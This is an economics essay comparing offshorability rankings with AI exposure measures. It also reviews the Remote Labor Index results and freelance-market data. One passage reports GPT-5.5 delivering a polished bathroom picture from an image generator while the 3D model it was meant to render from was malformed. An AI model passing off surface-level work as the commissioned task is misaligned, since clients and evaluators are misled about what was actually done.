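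Some of the disagreement between workers and coders came from the questions. Coders rated 80.7 percent of production jobs offshorable, but only 13.5 percent of production workers thought their own jobs were. The workers did have to be at the factory, but the coders took into account that the factory could move. Among managers and people in business and finance, 46.3 percent thought they could work remotely, while coders put the figure at 16.4 percent. Blinder and Krueger trusted the coders' ratings more.

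The survey's most surprising finding was that routine work was no more offshorable than other work on any of its three measures. Roughly half the workers said that short, repetitive tasks took up more than half their day. By workers' own classification, 18.3 percent of these routine jobs were offshorable, compared with 32.2 percent of other jobs. The inferred measure showed a similar gap, but the coders' ratings showed almost no difference.

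The finding doesn't quite refute Levy and Murnane, who had argued that tasks with explicit rules suited both software and offshoring, because Blinder and Krueger asked about repetition, not explicit rules. One person in their survey cleaned tables and mopped bathroom floors, work that is probably repetitive but has to be done in the building. Still, the result shows that offshorable jobs were not simply the routine jobs that older software could take over.

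Some jobs were offshorable without being routine. Blinder's examples include statistical analysis, computer programming, editing manuscripts and analysing securities. A programmer of the 2000s couldn't have written down rules for most of this work, so offshorability would have been a poor guide to what software could do at the time. Current AI does much of the work in all four. Offshorability might therefore be a better guide to what today's AI can do.

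### Comparing offshorability with AI exposure

To compare the two, one needs a measure of AI exposure. The standard one comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had OpenAI's GPT-4 classify the tasks in O*NET. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, explain, a task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. It scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could do this alone, ½ if the system would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is then

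exposure = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × task score)

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk spends 50 percent of her time entering invoices (scored 1), 30 percent matching payments in the bank's own system (scored ½) and 20 percent opening post and filing paper (scored 0). Her exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. It would be 0.5 if tasks that need extra software scored 0, and 0.8 if they scored 1. Mouchel and colleagues found that their own index counts more or fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's depending on this choice of score, which data cannot settle.

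In 2026, Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory proposed "observed exposure", a measure based on AI use. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in their sample of work done with Anthropic's Claude models and scores at least 0.5 on Eloundou's measure. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, and score higher when people hand them over to Claude than when they work on them with Claude.

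Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match had a positive score. A zero may mean that AI can't help, or that people use another company's product. Across 756 groups of occupations, observed exposure and Eloundou's scores have a correlation of 0.64. Some of this correlation is built in, because Massenkoff and McCrory use Eloundou's scores to decide which tasks can count.

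Estimates of what AI could do agree better with each other than the offshorability rankings do. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.848 across 889 occupations between Eloundou's scores and an earlier index by Edward Felten and colleagues. This agreement doesn't show that either measure is accurate, but it makes a comparison with offshorability depend less on which one is used.

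In *Towards the Terminator Economy*, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) correlate offshorability with AI exposure directly. They had three small open AI models rate more than 19,000 tasks from 1 to 5 by how well language models, image-processing systems and robots could perform them. The resulting index had a statistically significant positive correlation with an offshorability index that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had built from O*NET ratings, but a much stronger one with Felten's AI index. It correlated negatively with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's older estimates of which jobs computers could take over, which lean towards routine work. These results fit the survey's finding that offshorability was no longer closely tied to routine work.

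This result needs caution because the models were far weaker than current ones and the ratings covered robots as well as software. The offshorability index is also mechanical, and Blinder's own mechanical ranking barely matched his judgement. No published study appears to correlate Blinder's scores with a measure of exposure to current AI, so the rest of the comparison relies on related measures and on particular occupations and industries.

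The potential for remote work is closely related to offshorability. In a preliminary paper, *Remote Work and AI*, Gallacher (2024) found that American occupations with more potential for remote work tend to be more exposed to AI. Among equally exposed jobs, he found that those with more potential for remote work tend to be less complementary to AI, meaning that AI is less likely to help the worker and more likely to replace the work. If this second finding holds up, it supports the argument from outsourcing better than the correlation with exposure does, because the argument concerns tasks that AI takes over rather than ones it speeds up.

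Offshorability and AI exposure match quite well by industry. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured AI exposure in 9.4 million American job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. The table compares their results with Blinder and Krueger's survey.

| Industry | Exposure to generative AI (Wang and colleagues) | Offshorable, workers' own view | Offshorable, coders' view |
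|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | Among the highest | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Professional services | Among the highest | 58.3% | 34.4% |
| Information | Among the highest | 46.2% | 35.1% |
| Manufacturing | Neither highest nor lowest | 27.3% | 50.3% |
| Retail | Among the lowest | 17.5% | 10.1% |
| Transport and warehousing | Among the lowest | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| Hotels and restaurants | Among the lowest | 9.7% | 0.5% |

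Manufacturing is the main exception, and it shows why the overall correlation is weak. Factory work is offshorable because its products can be shipped, but a language model can't do physical tasks such as pressing clothes. Blinder gave textile pressers an offshorability score of 75, one point above software engineers, while Wang and colleagues ranked pressers among the ten occupations least exposed to AI, with a score of 0.057. According to Moncarz and colleagues, about 9 million of the 37.8 million jobs Blinder counted as offshorable were in production, construction and extraction. His list is therefore a better guide to work that AI could do if those jobs are removed.

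Some jobs judged impossible to offshore do score as exposed to AI. Blinder put doctors in that group, yet Eloundou's measure gives general paediatricians an exposure of 48 percent. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that this overstates what AI can do in a doctor's surgery. Even so, a paediatrician has to see children in person but also writes notes and letters that someone elsewhere, or AI, could draft. Blinder rated whole occupations, so he could not count this paperwork separately.

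Offshorability and AI exposure also differ in how they relate to pay and education. Among the 291 occupations Blinder scored individually, offshorability had a rank correlation of just 0.08 with education and 0.01 with wages, since the list runs from mathematicians to machine operators. AI exposure rises with skill. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of Britain, places higher managerial, professional and technical workers at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, and skilled trades, personal service and sales workers at the 29th. The two rankings therefore can't match closely, though removing factory jobs from Blinder's list would probably make them more similar, because many of those jobs need little formal education.

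Hairdressers, taxi drivers and hotel cleaners score low on both offshorability and AI exposure. Because such jobs make up a large part of the workforce, the two scores can be correlated overall even if they are unrelated among office jobs, which are most of what remains. A useful test would compare office jobs only, and check whether AI takes over more of a bookkeeper's work (offshorability score 84) than a sales manager's (26).

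Exposure scores also leave out conditions that the argument from outsourcing depends on. If an AI system halved the time a bill collector's call takes, the call would count as an exposed task whether or not the lender could separate it from the rest of the job or check the repayment plan.

Offshorability ratings may capture something that AI exposure scores miss, because they consider the setting of the work. Blinder and Krueger's coders rated jobs less offshorable if they needed cultural sensitivity, as reading the news does, and the Bureau's economists did the same for jobs that needed local knowledge. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to assess whether firms could automate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In its explanations, the model tended to rate automation as less feasible where a task depended on local knowledge and trusted relationships.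 This pattern comes from a language model's reasoning rather than the experience of firms, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis. If it is right, some of the factors that kept work from moving abroad will also slow its automation by AI.

Blinder and Krueger's coders judged 6.5 percent of jobs that require a licence offshorable, compared with 24.3 percent of other jobs. Part of the gap must arise because nurses and other licensed workers deal with people in person, but a large difference remained after the researchers allowed for occupation and industry. Foreign radiologists could easily read American scans, but licensing largely prevents it, so hospitals that outsource this work send it to cheaper parts of the United States, such as Indiana, rather than abroad. Under Eloundou's question about saving time, reading a scan would count as exposed whatever the licensing law required.

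## Did the offshorability rankings predict what happened before 2022?

Blinder published his scores in 2007, so there are about fifteen years of employment data from before generative AI could affect them. These data can't strictly test the scores, because he never said which jobs firms would move. He warned readers not to treat the scores as probabilities, and said the records of past offshoring were too scant to calculate any. He reports a bolder forecast from the consultancy Forrester Research, which expected the United States to lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015.

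### Ozimek's test

The most direct test is the economist Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, published by the freelance marketplace Upwork in September 2019. Ozimek matched Blinder's scores to 414 occupations in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and compared them with job growth over the following decade. He found that the occupations Blinder considered easier to offshore had grown neither faster nor slower than the others.

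The relationship was statistically insignificant however Ozimek set up the comparison. He ran it with large occupations counting for more and with all occupations counting equally. Blinder hadn't given exact scores to the jobs he thought impossible to offshore, so Ozimek set them all at 25, then repeated the test without them. He also tried dropping the occupations whose scores he had averaged from several of Blinder's.

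Blinder's scores identified work that people could do at a distance, and Ozimek did find a strong relationship between the scores and working from home. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest scores.

But few people worked at home in 2017. Blinder and Krueger's survey had found about a quarter of jobs offshorable. Even if everyone who worked at home had held an offshorable job, people would still have done about four-fifths of offshorable jobs elsewhere, mostly in ordinary workplaces rather than abroad.

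To explain why firms hadn't hired more people abroad, Ozimek used Upwork's own records. American clients there hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, and many said that a shared language and culture helped. Clients outside the United States hired about as many Americans as Indians. But Americans could be the largest group without being a majority, so American clients could still have sent most of their work abroad. Upwork also earns money when companies hire remotely, which gave it a reason to present remote work as good news for American workers. The employment test is less open to that objection because anyone can repeat it with public data.

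### What an unchanged job count can hide

A test like Ozimek's can miss a modest loss of jobs because growth varies widely between occupations for reasons unrelated to offshoring. Official projections for 2004 to 2014, which Blinder quotes, ranged from a 36 percent fall for jobs such as file clerk to a rise of more than 50 percent for jobs such as home health aide. If growth rates typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points and a quarter of the 414 occupations are offshorable, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about ten points between the offshorable occupations and the rest.

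The 3.4 million job losses that Forrester forecast would have been about 12 percent of the 28.9 million jobs that Blinder put in his two most offshorable categories. On these assumptions, Ozimek would very probably have noticed a loss that large, but he would have had less than an even chance of noticing a loss half that size.

Offshoring can also create jobs at the firms that use it. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) illustrate this in *Explaining Job Polarization* with an example inspired by the economist Paul Krugman. Each hamburger needs one bun and one patty, and a new machine halves the labour needed to make a patty. Hamburgers get cheaper, people buy more, and the bakers who make the buns get more work, although their own job hasn't changed.

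The example works the same way if half of the patty-making moves abroad. Say a company employs ten bun-makers and ten patty-makers, and the lower price doubles its sales. It now needs twenty of each, but ten of the patty-makers are abroad, so it still employs ten at home. Someone who compared patty-makers with hairdressers, whose numbers hadn't changed either, would conclude that offshoring had made no difference, but a comparison with bun-makers would show that patty-makers had missed out on all the job growth.

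Ozimek compared occupations across the whole economy, so he could have made the hairdresser comparison without realizing it. Doubled sales are an extreme case, but many jobs with high offshorability scores were in industries like software that were growing quickly anyway. Firms could have sent much of their programming to India while the number of American programmers still grew as fast as the average occupation.

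Offshoring may also lower workers' pay instead of eliminating their jobs. In *Why are American Workers getting Poorer?*, Ebenstein, Harrison and McMillan (2015) measured how exposed each occupation was to globalisation and associated the offshoring of work to low-wage countries with falling wages for American workers. They argue that researchers who don't look at occupations miss this effect. There was a hint of it in Blinder's 2004 data, where the most offshorable occupations paid significantly less than others with similar education. But firms had moved few service jobs abroad by then, so the gap could have had other causes.

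So Ozimek's result is good evidence against a wave of job losses concentrated in offshorable occupations. It is weaker evidence that little work moved.

### Offshorable work and routine work

To avoid comparing patty-makers with hairdressers, a study has to compare occupations within the same industry. Goos and colleagues did this with data on hours worked in 16 Western European countries, where middle-paid jobs had been shrinking relative to both high-paid and low-paid ones. They wanted to know whether technology or offshoring was responsible. In simplified form, they estimated

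log(hours) = (a × R + b × F) × year + other terms

R is how routine an occupation is and F is how offshorable it is, both measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. The other terms include the industry's output and costs, so that growth in an industry doesn't mask the decline of an occupation. The estimates of a and b give the difference in annual growth between an average occupation and one that is a standard deviation more routine or more offshorable.

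The 2011 version covers 1993 to 2006 and measures F by counting real cases. The researchers went through 415 news summaries of European companies' offshoring plans and noted which occupations each company was moving. The 2014 version, *Explaining job polarization*, extends the data to 2010. It measures F by the rating that Blinder and Krueger's professional coders gave each job, and R by an index from the economists David Autor and David Dorn that is high for jobs with a lot of routine work and little abstract or manual work. The table shows the estimated effects on annual growth in hours, in percent.

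| Version | How the researchers estimated it | More routine | More offshorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Both measures together, 16 countries | −1.44 | −0.21 (could be zero) |
| 2011 | Both together, eight countries with data on industries' capital | −1.28 | −0.68 |
| 2014 | Both together | −1.06 | +0.18 (could be zero) |
| 2014 | Each on its own | −0.93 | −0.40 |

The effect of routine work is large and fairly stable. At 1.06 percent a year, an occupation one standard deviation more routine than average would have about 17 percent fewer hours after 17 years than it otherwise would. The coders' ratings of offshorability predict slower growth on their own, but not once the researchers account for routine work. The margin of error in the online appendix then makes a loss of more than about 3 percent from offshorability over the 17 years unlikely.

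The routineness and offshorability measures overlap, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 21 occupations in the study. Blinder and Krueger found that repetitive jobs were no more offshorable than others, but this index counts finger dexterity and working to set tolerances as routine. Those traits are typical of factory work, which also scores high on offshorability. When machine operators lose jobs, it is therefore hard to tell whether their work was automated or moved to a factory in Poland.

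Goos and colleagues also calculated how much technology and offshoring each contributed to the fall in middle-paid occupations' share of hours, which was 7.8 percentage points between 1993 and 2006. In their preferred version of the model, with each industry's output held constant, the two causes together account for 5.8 points and technology alone for 4.7, which leaves roughly one point for offshoring.

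These estimates cover occupations as broad as "office clerks", so they could miss a collapse in one kind of clerical work. The routine measure is also debatable. Its 2011 version rated office clerks less routine than average, even though their share of hours fell by almost two percentage points and companies had announced offshoring their work more often than that of any other office occupation.

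The coders' ratings did much better at predicting which work companies moved. The online appendix by Goos and colleagues compares the ratings with the news reports. Occupations that the coders had rated a standard deviation more offshorable had 0.6 of a standard deviation more reported cases, and the ratings explained about 39 percent of the variation. Machine operators topped both lists. The ratings' main error among professional jobs was for engineers and scientists, whom the coders rated well above average although companies reported moving few of them.

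The same appendix tests a rating based only on whether a worker must be on site. If anything, on-site jobs moved more often, since a company can move the whole site. This supports Blinder's decision to ask whether the unit, as well as the worker, could move.

The ratings therefore matched where offshoring happened reasonably well but predicted employment poorly. Knowing where offshoring happened would still help in finding tasks to give to AI. But companies had announced only a few hundred cases in six years, and newspapers are more likely to notice a factory closing than a finance department sending its invoices to a supplier.

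### When Japan's office workers went home

The pandemic showed that firms had kept a lot of work on site that could be done elsewhere. *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?* (Baldwin and Okubo, 2023) uses a survey of about 10,000 Japanese workers, repeated seven times between March 2020 and mid-2022. The share who teleworked rose from 6 percent before the pandemic to 25 percent when the first state of emergency ended, then settled at 16 or 17 percent. The government had only asked people to stay at home, with no penalties for refusing. The jobs had hardly changed in those few months, so many of them must already have been suitable for remote work.

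Baldwin and Okubo wanted to know whether firms use remote workers instead of automation or alongside it. They first compared two American indexes, one of how easily people can do an occupation from home and the other Frey and Osborne's estimates of how easily computers could take it over. Across 38 broad occupations, they found no clear correlation. Only about a tenth of the workers they classified were in occupations that scored above average on both, such as general clerks and people who operate office machines. Whether people could do a job remotely was therefore a poor guide to whether experts in the 2010s thought computers could take it over. This is weaker evidence about current AI, because Frey and Osborne's estimates tend to rate routine work as easier to automate.

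They then looked at workers' survey answers about which of 16 types of software their companies used. Some, such as video meetings and shared files, help people work remotely. Others, such as accounting systems and robotic process automation, automate office work. Robotic process automation copies what a clerk does on a screen by opening forms, typing and pasting.

The pandemic pushed firms into telework but didn't directly push them to automate. Baldwin and Okubo found that the use of telework software and automation software rose together, and that occupations that used a lot of one in 2020 also used a lot of the other. If remote workers and automation were alternatives, firms that adopted more telework software should instead have bought less automation software.

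In *Software automation and teleworkers as complements and substitutes*, Baldwin and Okubo describe their survey results as weak, preliminary evidence that remote work and automation are complements. A company with a large software budget will probably buy more of every kind. The automation category also includes personnel systems, which don't necessarily replace anyone, and the survey did not count workers replaced by software. Most of the teleworkers were a company's own staff working from home rather than suppliers abroad.

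Still, offshoring and automation by AI could plausibly go together. When an accounts department starts working from home, someone has to put its paper invoices online, where software can read them too. Machine translation would take work from translators while making other work easier to offshore, because a bookkeeper abroad who writes poor English can use it to serve American clients.

### Why X-rays stayed and dictation left

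Radiology and medical transcription both look easy to offshore because the work can arrive and leave as a file. A radiologist reads a scan and writes a report on it, and a transcriptionist types up a doctor's recorded dictation for the patient's record.

People feared that American radiologists would lose their work to India, and later to AI. Blinder assumed that very few doctors' jobs would ever move abroad, and cited a 2006 paper by Frank Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu, who regarded the offshoring of radiology as an urban myth. Licensing largely kept the work in the United States, as the previous section explained.

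Radiology is therefore an awkward case for the argument from outsourcing. Hospitals buy readings from outside, which shows they can separate the task from the rest of their work and accept the result from a distance. Yet AI's early success on radiology benchmarks didn't put radiologists out of work, as Garicano noted. A hospital that buys a reading is also buying the judgement of someone who is licensed to give it and liable if it is wrong, which neither software nor an unlicensed radiologist in India could supply.

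Radiologists' workload also depends on demand for scans. If an AI draft cut a reading from ten minutes to eight, with the radiologist still looking at the scan and signing the report, the same number of scans would take a fifth less of radiologists' time. But if quicker and cheaper readings led doctors to order 25 percent more scans, radiologists would work as many hours as before. This calculation would no longer hold if the law changed to let software sign reports, and hospitals that already buy readings from outside could then switch to software most easily.

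Transcription had no such protection. Blinder ranked it among the most offshorable jobs in 2007 and noted that firms had already moved some of it abroad. Typists don't need a medical licence, and the doctor who dictated the note remains responsible for it. She can check it quickly because she knows what she said, and she can use the recording to confirm an error such as "hypotension" for "hypertension".

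Speech recognition later took over much of the typing, and many transcriptionists moved to correcting the software's drafts. The features that let a typist abroad do the job also made it suitable for software, and transcription companies had recordings and finished notes of the kind used to train speech recognition. Someone using outsourcing to predict which tasks software would take over would have identified transcription before it happened.

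American job counts wouldn't show how much of the change was due to offshoring and how much to software, because the number of transcriptionists in the United States falls either way. Software can also reduce the work done by typists abroad without changing the American count. To see whether software was replacing those typists, researchers would need to count how many notes they produced each year and how many notes began as a software draft.

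A ranking based only on how easily files can be sent elsewhere would place hospital scans and dictation close together, since both could be handled outside the hospital. But the work of transcribing dictation moved abroad, while American doctors continued to read most scans. Predicting that difference also required knowing who was allowed to sign the result.

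## Has AI replaced work that clients put out to freelancers?

Freelance platforms avoid much of the trouble with national job counts because they record individual projects. On Upwork or Fiverr, a client describes the work in writing, agrees a price with a stranger, and accepts or rejects what comes back. Every completed project has therefore met the conditions in the argument from outsourcing, at least in that client's opinion. Researchers can count the postings, track the payments, and give an old brief to an AI system to see whether a client would have accepted the result.

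The first section's caution about contracts that are easy to end also applies to freelance work. According to *AI's first substitution*, an article from Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending, companies can let a freelance contract lapse without severance pay or a human resources process, so a fall in freelance work doesn't by itself show that AI has become good at that work.

### What AI can do with a freelancer's brief

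The most direct test of AI's ability to do freelance work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours each through Upwork, and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each project consists of the written brief, the files that came with it, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

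The examples in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* include remodelling an engagement ring with a different stone, making a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, and drawing a floor plan from a scan.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The car-loan company's call would be excluded for two of these reasons, because the agent has to talk to the borrower and the lender has to wait six months to see the result.

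Trained evaluators and subject experts compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people judge each result, and the majority decides. The researchers had tried using a checklist for each project, but an AI system could satisfy the items and still produce unprofessional work, especially in design. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

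In October 2025 Manus had the best score, completing 2.5 percent of the projects, or six out of 240. Manus is an AI agent, a system that can operate a computer through many steps on its own. Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, breaks down the failures. About 46 percent involved amateurish work, 36 percent incomplete work, such as videos cut short, and 18 percent corrupt or wrongly formatted files. Some projects failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly in sound effects, logos and advertisements, report writing, data retrieval, and separating vocals from music.

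Those scores contradicted the strong claim that if clients can outsource a task, AI can do it. Clients had separated, described and paid for this kind of work, yet AI could do almost none of it to a professional standard. The scores didn't test the weaker claim that AI will take over outsourced tasks before similar in-house ones, because the index contains no in-house tasks.

The scores have since risen quickly. The table combines the results from the Center for AI Safety with newer ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and converts each rate into a number of projects.

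| AI system | Developer | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
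| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's score was at first provisional. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, when the model stood at 16.1 percent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Hinchcliffe (2026) notes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and warns that its score doesn't mean AI can do 41 percent of the world's jobs.

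The projects stayed the same throughout, so the rise didn't come from their becoming more separable or easier to verify. Both the models and their working conditions improved. In 2025 an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved the results, but didn't publish how much of the rise came from it.

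AI can be worth trying even if it often fails, because a client can give a project to AI first and hire a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. On a $200 project, this would save an average of $5 at the 2025 success rate of 2.5 percent and about $83 at the latest rate of 41.3 percent, before the cost of trying AI. If each attempt costs $40 to run and takes $25 worth of a manager's time to judge, trying AI first would lose the client $60 per project at the 2025 rate and gain about $18 at the latest rate. This assumes that AI does as well on $200 projects as on the others, and that the manager can tell good work from bad.

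That second assumption is demanding. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.25 percent. Even if it passed every good result, about two-thirds of what it passed was unacceptable. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

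One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking one. But it made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

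The index also gives buyers no easy way to guess which projects AI can do. The AI systems succeeded about as often on work that took professionals many hours as on work that took them a few. They couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

### When the work isn't a separate project

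A freelance brief leaves out much of what employees do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on the index to be more useful in practice. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a digital profession from start to finish.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real in-house tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which had matched the professional on 99 freelance projects.

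The argument from outsourcing predicts this pattern, but it's weak evidence. Research may be harder than designing a logo, and a good employee may have to meet a higher standard than a freelancer hired only once. A proper test would again need the same kind of task from both sources, such as an advertisement that a company's own designer made and one that the company bought on Upwork.

### Which postings fell and which rose

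Economists have mostly measured AI's effect on demand for freelance work with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how demand for different kinds of work changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs a month before the release and 700 afterwards, while postings for video editing fell from 1,000 to 900. If the two would otherwise have moved together, AI accounts for the extra 200 postings a month that writing lost.

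The method would overstate the loss if some clients spent their savings from writing on extra videos. Video postings would then have fallen less than they would have without AI, making the gap between writing and video postings too wide. The method would understate the loss if AI also replaced some video work.

Stevens (2026) summarises several such studies in *Payrolls to Prompts* before adding his own. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large falls in job postings for writing, coding and image creation. Other researchers found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI lost work and earnings. In one study, demand for skills that AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for building chatbots and programming machine-learning systems held steady or rose. Another study found that ChatGPT helped some freelancers move into programming,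 so falling demand for one kind of work may have increased competition in another.

A longer study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a much smaller fall. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

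The two results can both be right, because a broad category contains many kinds of work. If writing makes up a fifth of a category and demand for it falls by 35 percent while demand for the rest stays the same, the whole category shrinks by 7 percent. Someone looking for tasks that AI has taken over would need the narrower figures.

Siddiq and Zhang also looked at how clients chose among freelancers. In the exposed categories, a freelancer's profile, including education, work history and client ratings, became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got the work, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Clients may care less about a profile if AI helps average freelancers produce work as good as an expert's, or if clients now hire mainly for jobs that need little expertise. The change also affected freelancers who kept their clients.

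Upwork's own researchers, Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026), report in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that demand for the most sought-after skills has been stable. But a list of the skills clients want most leaves out any they have stopped wanting, and Upwork has an interest in reassuring the freelancers who use it.

Upwork data in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) showed that clients wanted less repetitive coding but still looked for experienced developers for complex projects. Freelancers whose jobs were at least a quarter coding earned 11 percent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Pay can rise while the amount of work falls, as it did for Garicano's travel agents, so the increase doesn't show that programmers as a group were better off.

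AI has also created work for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. Listings for cleaning up AI output rose by 87 percent, according to a Guardian report described in Southern's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026). Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for cleanup, perhaps because clients with a finished-looking draft think most of the work is done.

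### Why demand fell before AI could do the projects

Many clients had stopped buying writing and translation before October 2025, when the best AI system could do only 2.5 percent of the projects in the index. The score was low despite this change partly because the index contains little of either kind of work. It was built to include more design, video, audio and architecture than earlier tests, which had concentrated on software, research and writing.

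Clients also don't need AI to match a professional. Suppose a café owner would value a professional's logo at $100 and an AI logo at $40. If the professional charges $80 and the AI costs $1, she gains $20 from hiring the professional and $39 from using the AI. An evaluator would correctly reject the AI logo, but the café owner would still choose it. The index therefore understates how much work clients might stop buying from freelancers, particularly cheap work whose quality doesn't matter much to them.

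AI can replace a freelancer without doing the whole job. A marketing manager who used to pay a freelancer $150 for a blog post might instead spend 40 minutes writing it with ChatGPT. The freelancer loses the work, but a person still does part of it, and the task has moved back into the firm, as Serôdio expected. Counts of job postings can't distinguish this case from one where AI wrote the whole blog post.

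### What companies spent instead

Company payments can show whether the clients who stopped hiring freelancers were also the ones buying AI. Stevens, director of applied sciences at Ramp, used the company's records of card payments and bank transfers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He included companies that had paid a freelance marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022. He tracked their payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

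More than half of the companies that spent money on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Payments to the marketplaces only began to shrink steadily in 2024, so some of the early fall in their share came from growth in other spending.

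Stevens then divided the companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release. If AI replaces freelancers, the companies that relied on them most should have cut back most and bought the most AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points, relative to the lightest users.

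In his best-known result, he estimates that the heaviest users spent about $0.03 more on AI for every dollar they cut from their spending on freelancers. For the next group down, the figure is $0.30, and it is statistically significant only in the last quarter. He thinks the true figure lies between the two.

The three-cent figure is imprecise even for the heaviest users. The two changes Stevens reports give 0.8/15, or about five cents. He also says companies save by a factor of 20 to 25, which implies four or five cents, while three cents would mean a factor of 33. He calculated the ratio from 500 random resamplings of the data, which may explain some of the gap.

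These figures count only how much more heavy users of freelancers spent on AI than light users did, so they don't show what it costs to do a dollar's worth of freelance work with AI. If every company in the data had bought $1,000 of AI, and the heavy users had also stopped hiring freelancers, the difference in AI spending would be zero and AI would seem to have replaced the freelancers at no cost.

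The totals give a very different ratio. The marketplaces' share of spending fell by 0.52 points and the AI companies' share rose by 2.85, so companies put about $5.50 more into AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers. Most of that AI spending must have gone to uses other than replacing freelancers, such as AI for employees or for the companies' own products. Neither ratio measures how much AI a freelancer's work requires.

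Stevens leaves out other costs because his data don't show them. He couldn't identify payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for AI, and the payments he counts don't cover the engineers and computers that a company may need to run AI. They also don't cover the time employees spend writing instructions and checking results, which cost far more than the AI itself in the earlier examples.

Another problem is that Stevens picked out the heavy users by their spending in one quarter, when some companies will have been in the middle of an unusually large project. Suppose a company paid freelancers $20,000 to build a website that quarter and didn't need another. If it later bought $600 of AI subscriptions, its records would show three cents of AI spending for every dollar cut from freelancers, even though AI hadn't replaced anyone. Stevens notes as a warning sign that the heaviest users' freelance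 spending was already unusually high at the end of 2021, but points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

The index gives a rough check on the price. A $50 budget for a $200 project is 25 cents per dollar of freelance work, before counting failed attempts. If companies really did replace a dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI, they must mostly have replaced simpler work than the projects in the index, such as short pieces of writing. Stevens can't check this because the payment records don't show what the freelancers did.

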